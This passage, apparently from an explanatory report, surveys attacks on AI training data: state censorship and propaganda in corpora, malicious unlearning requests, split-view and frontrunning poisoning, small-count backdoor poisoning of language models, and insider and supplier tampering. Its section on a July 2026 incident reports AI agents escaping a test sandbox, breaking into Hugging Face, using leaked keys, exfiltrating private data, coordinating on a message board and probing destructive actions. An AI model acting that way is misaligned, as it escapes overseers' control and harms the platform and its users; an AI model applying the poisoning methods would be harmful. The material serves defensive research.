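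That 93% depends partly on a 2025 decision to reclassify the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds make up only 0.19% of all pages in the 2025 English data, but they make up a far larger share in some languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, for example, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

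### Networks and governments

Internet providers can discard a crawler's packets, encrypted or not. Blocking a site by its address can also block unrelated sites, because thousands may share one content-delivery network's addresses. Providers have little reason of their own to block crawlers, but a government can order them to block a site for everyone.

China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off since soon after the site began, and continuously since May 2015. The block applies to connections from mainland China, so a crawler in another country can still fetch every page. It affects training data mainly by keeping people from writing pages. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) cites research on a 2005 block, which reduced contributions from mainland users and from users elsewhere, who had lost much of their audience.

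Mainland users mostly use Baidu Baike instead, an encyclopedia with 16 times as many entries. Its staff review edits before publication, and on sensitive subjects it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error. A crawler cannot collect an article that the censor never allowed anyone to publish. In the training data, its absence looks the same as that of an article nobody wanted to write, and there is no original for the learner to recover.

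### What a censored encyclopedia does to a model

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings built from the two encyclopedias. A word embedding is a simple kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers (here, 300), so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The same algorithm produced both sets, and only the text differed.

For each political word, such as "election", they calculated

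*s* = (average similarity to positive words) − (average similarity to negative words).

They did this with two sets of comparison words. One followed themes of Chinese government propaganda, with positive words like "stability" and negative words like "chaos". The other was a general dictionary of praise and criticism. They then divided the difference in *s* between the encyclopedias by its standard deviation to get an effect size, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative effect size means the embeddings from Baidu Baike were less favourable.

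| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and other denounced figures | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The result for dissidents on the general dictionary is the opposite of what Yang and Roberts expected. They think Baidu Baike has so little about these people that the embeddings contain no strong associations for them. For two-thirds of the 18 people they checked, Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person's entry, even though it is a sixteenth of Baidu Baike's size. Omission may have prevented the hostile associations that propaganda would have created.

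The researchers also used each set of embeddings to build programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. With the best of three methods, accuracy was 82.8% for Baidu Baike and 81.6% for Wikipedia, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no reason to prefer Wikipedia. But the errors went in different directions, with the Baidu Baike programs rating headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia programs did. This gap was smallest with the most accurate method.

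The experiment can't isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge. The two encyclopedias have different writers and readers, and censorship affects who writes as well as what they write, so the comparison can't show what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain.

### State media in current language models

Both authors later worked on a larger study of modern language models, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The team searched 189 million Chinese documents in a public training dataset for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked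 those sites would miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect on a model by further training Llama 2, which anyone can download and modify. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but less so.

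They then looked at commercial models in 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than their answers in English did. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, so the pattern isn't limited to the older models in the original study.

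This is strong evidence that government text reaches models and can influence them, but weaker evidence about censorship. The training experiment only added documents, and the comparison between countries is a correlation that can't separate what a government publishes from what it suppresses. A state can publish and suppress text at the same time, which gives it the powers of what theorists call a general contaminator.

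### Taking data out on request

People can also ask for data to be removed after someone has collected it. In a copyright takedown, a rights holder asks a host to delete an infringing copy. In a dataset opt-out, a site owner asks a dataset's maintainer to leave the site out. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right in some circumstances to have an organisation erase their personal data.

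Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The sure way to remove an example's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is the same operation as an omission attack, training on *D* \ *S*. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to approximate the result of retraining.

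A common way to make a model forget examples is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the model's error on those examples. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) points out that this procedure assumes the submitted examples were in the training data, and shows what an attacker can do if nobody checks.

The attacker starts with 10 to 100 genuine training images and asks the learner to forget slightly altered versions of them. To choose the alterations, the attacker simulates the unlearning step, measures the resulting model's error on all the other images, and adjusts the pixels to raise that error. The black-box version is harder because the attacker can only query the model's loss and has to estimate which changes would help.

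The white-box attack cut test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. With only ten images, the attack on ImageNet was erratic and lowered accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points, compared with 88 points with 100 images. The attacker could also ruin accuracy on one chosen class while keeping the loss on the others below 10 points.

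The black-box attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 1.3%. The paper's results for CIFAR-10 conflict. Its abstract gives a final accuracy of 8.5%, but the detailed results show accuracy falling by at most 38 points, which would leave it far above 8.5%.

### Checking removal requests

The learner could accept only images that exactly match a stored original, but this would reject the re-encoded copies that honest users often have. Huang and colleagues tested six looser checks that compared submitted images with the originals or with stored summaries of them. When the attacker kept the alterations small, the malicious images were often closer to the originals than honest JPEG-compressed copies were. Any threshold that accepted the honest copies would also have accepted the malicious images.

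The learner can avoid altered images by using each request only to look up the closest stored original, and forgetting that instead. But the attacker can still choose which originals to name, and so could do damage using only valid requests. Among 3,000 random choices of ten genuine images, the worst left the model with 30.9% error on the rest of the training data, compared with 3.8% for a normal request. Most of this damage must come from the shortcut rather than the missing images, since leaving ten images out of a training set of 50,000 would rarely make much difference.

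Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few organisations had deployed unlearning. They tested only image classifiers and variants of gradient ascent. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) has since designed malicious requests against language models that write out their reasoning, to corrupt both the reasoning and the answer.

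*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that the user supply only a name, rather than examples, and that the model's provider work out what to remove. This defence would stop an attacker from submitting doctored examples, but the provider would still have to check that the person making the request has a right to have that name forgotten.

Removal can also activate an earlier attack. Huang and colleagues cite work by Di and others on camouflaged poisoning, in which the attacker plants harmful examples and others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the second group is unlearned at the attacker's request. Crafted unlearning requests can also give a model a backdoor, according to work by Liu and others cited in *From Anchors to Supervision*. The theoretical limits on removing data don't rule this out, because approximate unlearning changes the model's parameters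 directly instead of retraining it on the remaining data.

### When is withholding data an attack?

If a birdwatcher refuses permission to collect the heron pictures on their site, the resulting dataset is the same as if a stranger had blocked the download. Whether it was an attack depends on whether the person who prevented the collection had authority over the pictures, and on what they were trying to achieve.

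The birdwatcher may refuse even if the model gets worse at herons, because she owes the learner nothing. Publishers make the same argument. Digital Content Next's letter states that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, meaning that crawlers should need permission in advance. Publishers also argue that they can't recover what they spend on reporting if readers get the news from a chatbot. Refusing gives them something to negotiate with, and some news sites already block every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company they have a licensing agreement with.

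Lawenda cites a study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Obeying every request will therefore tend to exclude more reputable reporting than misinformation from the training data. Longpre and colleagues add that the same blocks affect academic and non-commercial projects, which can seldom pay for licences. Google is less affected, since Prince estimates that it can see 3.2 times as many pages as OpenAI.

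Both arguments can be right. The skew is a reason for developers to pay for news, or at least to check what their datasets have lost, but it doesn't give them a right to take the articles. The evidence so far also shows a change in the data much more clearly than a change in model outputs.

Whether someone has the authority to withhold data is a separate question from why they withhold it. A polluter may own all its sensor readings but pass on only the convenient ones to mislead. A censoring government may have legal authority over a website and still intend to control what people, and now models, can learn. A web-shop platform that opts its customers out of data collection may be acting in their interest, but the learner can't tell whether any of them agree.

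Attackers could also fake a refusal from a site's owner, for instance by sending a false takedown notice or by breaking into the site and editing its robots.txt. A learner that respects refusals would then omit the data itself. To train an open language model, *Apertus* (2025) removed every site that blocked any of a list of AI crawlers, and applied each block retroactively to pages from all earlier crawls. This respects the wishes of owners who learned too late that their pages were training data, but someone who briefly controls a site, perhaps because its domain lapsed, could also remove years of its pages from the next dataset by adding one line to robots.txt.

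## How can web data be altered before it is downloaded?

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes a listed file after it is indexed but before it is downloaded. The attacker needs lasting control of the file's address, because clients may download the dataset at any time. In frontrunning, the attacker briefly edits a public page just before a curator saves a copy, which requires only permission to edit and a predictable collection time. Carlini and colleagues introduced both attacks and measured how much data each could reach, without poisoning any real dataset.

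### Buying addresses on the list

An attacker could take over a listed address by breaking into the website, but buying a lapsed domain name is easier. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups from two data centres found no record of it, then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last two columns give minimum figures.

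| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

For $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.01% to 0.61% of the images in each of the ten datasets according to the paper's table, or 0.02% to 0.79% according to its text. In July 2023, 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 for one year.

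Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

Buying domains is only useful to an attacker if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the roughly 15 million requests a month that the domains received. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

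The researchers' servers answered every image request with "404 Not Found", which makes standard download tools skip the image. This removed nothing from the datasets, because the images had already disappeared when the domains lapsed. But the owner of a working domain could send the same reply to withhold images that still exist. Each request names a file, so the owner could choose which images to withhold, for example by delivering the birdwatcher's photos of standing herons and reporting the photos of flying ones missing.

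### What 1,000 swapped images did

An attacker who owns an image's domain can't change the image's caption in the dataset, but can choose which captions to exploit. For example, to make a model label one particular photograph of a heron as a crane, the attacker could find 1,000 images whose captions mention cranes and whose domains are for sale, buy those domains, and put the heron photograph at each image's address.

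Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, with a model that learns to match pictures to captions. They tried to make the model give a wrong label to each of ten pictures, using 1,000 altered images per picture, and succeeded for 60% of the ten. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat ten harmless pictures as explicit. Probably nine of these ten attacks worked, since the paper gives the success rate as "above 90%" in one place and 90% in another.

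Each attack altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, but the researchers ran all twenty attacks on a single model, so they altered about 0.005% in total. Each attack targeted one particular picture, so the results don't show that altering 1,000 images would make a model mislabel every flying heron.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and images since a dataset's release. They found one in CC-3M, where a domain speculator's server answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed by August 2022, and they could examine only a few thousand domains. They could have missed a small attack, and the search doesn't cover later years.

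### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Training data usually comes from Wikipedia's downloadable snapshots, because the site forbids crawling its live pages. If someone adds a false statement to an article just before the snapshot program copies that article, the statement stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later.

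When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, its snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied nine hours into one snapshot would be copied about nine hours into the next. The researchers estimated that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within an hour of when the article was copied. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

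A false edit misses the snapshot if the program has already copied the article, or if an editor removes the edit before the program copies it. Allowing for both, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. They describe this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but that would require editing every article. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, so a real attacker would reach far fewer. But the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cared about a few articles could keep trying. The figure is untested because the researchers made no edits themselves.

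Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is more predictable. Models for those languages also often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

### Which fixes did maintainers adopt?

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added image hashes to prevent split-view poisoning: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

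Checking images against their original hashes is optional because it discards so much good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but nearly all the programs people had written to download them ignored the hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

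The paper's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity protection is absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked such protection. The reviewers are right that the attack doesn't defeat any security mechanism, but a client whose dataset has no hashes is still vulnerable to it.

To counter frontrunning, researchers suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of the articles from a single malicious edit. An attacker who kept restoring the edit would succeed more often. The researchers also suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90%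 within a day, so only a fifth as many would remain after a day as after five minutes. Neither change would stop a false statement that editors don't notice.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to its snapshots. Their account of the fixes dates from 2024, so it can't show which are still in place in 2026. Anyone who downloads one of these datasets now should check whether it has image hashes and whether their download tool verifies them.

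### How many altered documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The study was by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with university researchers.

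Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may compensate for the extra clean text in their training data.

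The same pattern held for other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German, and another made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The chatbot's backdoor was added during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

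The 250-document result is for a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which can disrupt a service but doesn't give the attacker control over what the model does. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether backdoors from the main training phase survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

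### Replications and challenges

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar pattern when fine-tuning both open and closed models, with the number of poisoned examples needed staying roughly constant as the dataset grows. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), however, found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones sometimes made the backdoor stronger. Its backdoor made a model answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. In one model, the rate of German answers rose from 0% with no clean data to 98.7% with the most clean data. In another test, which fixed the total number of examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and fell to 0% when all of them were.

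The two findings may be compatible. In their chatbot experiments, Souly and colleagues always included at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and the clean examples included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A model may need to see both kinds of example to learn that the trigger matters. If so, an attacker needs to supply enough poisoned examples but can usually count on whoever trains the model to supply the clean ones.

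Later training can also disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. The model was then trained on clean examples of which of two answers people prefer (preference training), and this deactivated the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger made a model that can operate a computer run an attacker's command. They planted this backdoor in the main training phase, and it survived several later stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another.

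With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, Hu and colleagues found a success rate of 1.4% in a single training run. The earlier study by Souly and colleagues found a far stronger effect with 250 documents, so more complex behaviours may need much more poison. But Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. Their 2,500 contained about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the earlier study's 250. Document counts are therefore a poor measure of poison unless the documents are similar in length. Hu and colleagues also did not try the stronger trigger with so few documents.

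### Does altered text survive filtering?

These experiments put poison directly into the training data, but text from the web first has to get through the developer's extraction and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often it does. The paper considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and so does not need to own a domain or time the posts carefully.

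To avoid harming real sites, the researchers took pages that Common Crawl had already saved and replaced existing comments with their own. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The table gives the share that passes each stage, out of those that passed the previous one.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
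| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, or one success per 750 pages tried. The inserted comments had little effect on whether a page passed, because the filters score whole pages and don't check for suspicious passages.

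At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough to create the same backdoor. The estimate also doesn't account for sites' defences against automated posting, and other developers' filters may work differently.

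Whether inserted text reaches the training data also depends on how it was inserted. Advertisements almost never reach it, because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the code that loads them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In one test, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 52.5% of the time without poisoned text and 63.7% of the time when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training tokens. Further training on clean instruction-following data reduced this difference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the bias.

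Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with backdoors working better in larger models. This may be because clean training data gives a model many chances to unlearn a general preference but never contains the backdoor's trigger.

### Protest poisoning

Some people alter data to protest against AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to fill the web with misleading text to make future models less reliable. Artists use tools such as Nightshade, which makes changes to a picture that people barely notice but that make the picture harder for a model to learn from.

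An artist who alters a picture before posting it doesn't need to buy a domain or time an edit. Hashes don't protect the learner, because the maintainer computes them from the altered picture. However, the picture has to pass any filters the maintainer applies when building the dataset. An image swapped in later avoids those filters, but the client may apply its own.

Making a model worse at everything probably takes far more poison than planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean data. The relative rise Δ approximately followed

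Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where ε is the share of the training data that is corrupted, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. The damage depends on the share of bad text and not on the number of documents. For a given *C* and *a*, protesters would have to produce ten times as much bad text to do the same damage to a dataset ten times as large.

Halder and colleagues didn't study protests, and their experiments don't include a developer's filters, which would make the protesters' task even harder. In the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues, poisoned text that was gibberish disappeared, while specific false claims often survived. Protesters who want to make a model generally useless may therefore achieve less than those who spread a particular falsehood.

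False data posted in protest can also harm people the protesters have no quarrel with. A birdwatcher who posts doctored heron pictures may mislead anyone who trains a model on them, whereas withholding her pictures would only leave a gap in the data. TechRadar argues that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more vulnerable than the big chatbots, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

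It is less clear whether doctored pictures survive filtering. TechRadar points out that AI companies clean their data before training, but gives no measurements for Nightshade. Graf and colleagues tested only text, and image filters use different criteria, such as whether a picture matches its caption.

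## What can an attacker do inside storage, dataset hosts and suppliers?

An attacker who gets into the storage that holds collected data doesn't have to alter a web page and hope that someone collects it before the page changes back. Storage services usually decide what a person or program may do by checking an account or an access key, a long string that works like a password. The damage an intruder can do depends largely on the permissions attached to that account or key.

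### Four permissions

An attacker with read permission can open and copy files. Write permission lets them create files and, usually, change existing ones, and delete permission lets them remove files. Permission to run code lets them start their own program on a machine that handles the data.

| Permission | Reading | Blocking | Delaying or reordering | Altering | Inserting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
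| Read | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Write new files only | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Write new and existing files | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run code in the data loader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone with write permission can block the heron photograph without deleting it, by overwriting it with a file that the loader can't decode and will skip. They can also reorder the training examples if the loader reads them in the order of a stored list. A key often carries several permissions, so someone who only needs to upload pictures may hold a key that can also delete them.

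A program that an attacker runs on a machine can normally do whatever that machine's own programs can do. It may also find other keys stored there that give the attacker new permissions. Permission to run code is therefore the hardest of the four to limit.

### Version history, pinned versions and backups

Many dataset hosts keep a history of every change. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, uses Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Git saves each change as a commit and identifies it by a hash of the contents and the history before it. If an attacker with write permission changes the caption "heron" to "crane", the host records a new commit and keeps the old one. The maintainer can see what changed and restore the earlier caption.

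A client can pin a dataset by requesting a particular commit instead of the latest version. An attacker can't alter that commit without changing its identifier, so they can at most make it unavailable. A readable name such as "version 2" gives weaker protection, because someone with write permission may be able to point it to a different commit. Pinning also doesn't help a client who chose a version that was already poisoned.

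Backups protect against deletion if the attacker can't delete them with the same key. They are less useful against an alteration that nobody notices for a long time. If a company keeps each backup for 30 days and discovers a false caption 45 days after the attacker inserted it, every remaining backup contains it. Restoring the data also doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the altered version.

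A learner's own cloud storage may have no version history, since the customer usually has to switch it on. Without it, an attacker who deletes a few hundred pictures may leave no trace except in the access logs, if the company keeps them.

### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes its users' datasets. OpenAI had been using the agents in ExploitGym, an internal test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, when they escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers. The agents gained much of the access that a poisoner would want, though poisoning training data doesn't seem to have been their goal.

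Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets automatically, for example to show visitors the first few rows. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in this process to run code on a server. Its later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the weaknesses differently. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one weakness revealed files on the server, including keys, and the other let the agents run code. In both accounts, the attacker was able to run code on Hugging Face's machines by uploading a dataset.

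According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the agents then ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that work together, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

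According to Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys. However, the agents opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

| What the agents could do | What they are known to have done |
|---|---|
| Read private datasets | Copied private rows and archives, some of them into public datasets |
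| Write to dataset repositories | Stored commands, results and stolen data there |
| Change private source code | Edited one repository and proposed a change, which never entered the product |
| Make destructive changes in the cloud | Only simulated them |
| Write to databases | Nothing that Hugging Face found on the machines it examined |

The entry on destructive changes comes from what Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account, told Fortune (2026). A simulated command checks whether the service would allow an action but does not carry it out. The agents therefore seem to have explored what they could delete and chosen to leave it alone, rather than being stopped by a limit that Hugging Face had set.

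### Did the agents alter public datasets?

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). Eleven days later, it reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and that no other customer-facing datasets were affected. Dubach warns against treating these five datasets as the full extent of the breach, because the count excludes internal systems.

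Later reports complicate the first finding. OpenAI reports that the agents installed a program that fetched new instructions from a public dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. In another case, agents took a 16-megabyte private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset repository that they had repurposed for storage. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack* reports that outside investigators found files in a public dataset belonging to an official Hugging Face account. The investigators believe the agents put the files there using a key stolen from a staff member.

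The agents inserted files into public dataset repositories, at least one of which apparently belonged to Hugging Face. None of the reports says that they changed or removed anyone's existing training examples. The original finding therefore still stands if "tampering" means changing the examples people train on, but not if it means any unauthorised write to a public dataset.

Most of the evidence comes from the two companies involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, but they studied how the agents behaved and did not check Hugging Face's datasets. Version history should have made checking them easier, since an ordinary edit to a public dataset would leave a commit. But a finding of no evidence covers only the records that someone examined, and Dubach makes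 the same point about the databases.

Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later told the Slush conference in Helsinki that the attackers had stolen no critical data, as reported in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. According to OpenAI's report, the agents obtained production credentials and private code, so his claim is hard to assess without knowing what he counts as critical.

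### Keys left in public

The agents got their first write access without breaking into anything. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI reports that it confirmed the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on an improvised message board where other agents could find them. About 1,200 agents communicated on this board, and 700 of them later joined the attack, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the outside investigation.

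Agents in an unrelated training run had done something similar in May, when they found six exposed user keys and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. In both cases the agents used the write access, but OpenAI doesn't report that they used these keys to change the owners' existing datasets.

If the maintainer of a heron dataset accidentally publishes her key, anyone who finds it can change the captions. The host accepts the key, and the version history lists the changes under her name. She can cancel the key once she knows about the leak, but that doesn't undo changes already made with it.

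An earlier incident exposed keys that users had deliberately stored with the host. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform, specifically to the secrets that applications there use to log in to other services. This access isn't evidence that anyone altered a dataset. The harm a thief could do with each secret depends on the permissions its owner gave it.

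### Replacing a trusted file in a cache

Organisations often keep local copies of files from outside suppliers in a cache, so their machines don't have to download them again. An attacker who can write to the cache can alter the files those machines receive without changing the supplier's originals.

The same agents did this to a cache inside OpenAI by exploiting a flaw that made it store their packaged program under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any other task had fetched or run the false program.

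The file in this case was software for a security test, not training data, but a cache of datasets could have the same weakness. A machine that asks for "the heron dataset" by name has to trust the cache to return the right one. Checking the file against a known hash would expose a substituted file.

### Insiders

An employee who prepares training data may need permission to read, change and delete all of it. If an engineer deletes 50 pictures of herons to sabotage the model, the activity in the storage service looks much the same as deleting 50 blurred pictures. Version history records the deletion, but someone still has to notice that it was wrong.

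Insiders also have knowledge that outside attackers usually lack. Barash and colleagues assumed in their omission experiments that the attacker had full access to the training set, which someone who maintains the archive ordinarily has. An insider can check whether other copies of a picture exist and delete those too.

Hashes offer little protection if the insider also creates them. A company can make tampering harder by having one person prepare the data and another approve each change, and by keeping logs that neither can edit. Small research groups may not have enough people to split these roles.

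### Suppliers and contracted annotators

A company that buys a finished dataset usually sees only what the supplier delivers. The supplier can leave out, alter or invent examples before delivery, and its digital signature will still be valid. The customer's version history begins with the delivered files, so it contains no earlier version to compare them with. Someone who breaks into the supplier and gains write access can do the same, and may affect several customers at once.

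Annotators, who write, label or rate examples, have much narrower access. They typically see the items assigned to them and submit an answer for each. They can't delete the heron photograph, but they can label it "crane", or skip it and hope that nobody else labels it. They don't have to bypass any security, because the learner asked for their judgement and has no correct answer to check it against.

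Asking several people about each picture limits what a few dishonest annotators can do. Suppose a fraction *p* of the annotators work for an attacker, the company assigns three annotators to each picture at random, and it takes the majority label. If the honest annotators are always right, the attacker controls the result for a share

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

of the pictures. With *p* = 5%, this is about 0.7%, compared with 5% if only one person labels each picture. In a dataset of 100,000 pictures, the attacker could mislabel about 725 instead of 5,000. The protection disappears if dishonest annotators can choose their own pictures, because they can all choose the same ones.

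This method is harder to use for tasks that language model developers often pay for, such as writing a good answer or choosing the better of two, because honest people disagree about these and disagreement is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. An attacker also may not need many examples. In a few days, one annotator could probably write as many as the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* needed.

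Clean preference data disabled that backdoor, but a developer may buy its preference data from the same supplier, so a dishonest group of annotators could influence both stages. The experiment shows what such examples can do once in the training data. It isn't evidence that annotators have planted any, and the researchers didn't have to get theirs past a supplier's quality checks.

### Changing only the order of genuine examples

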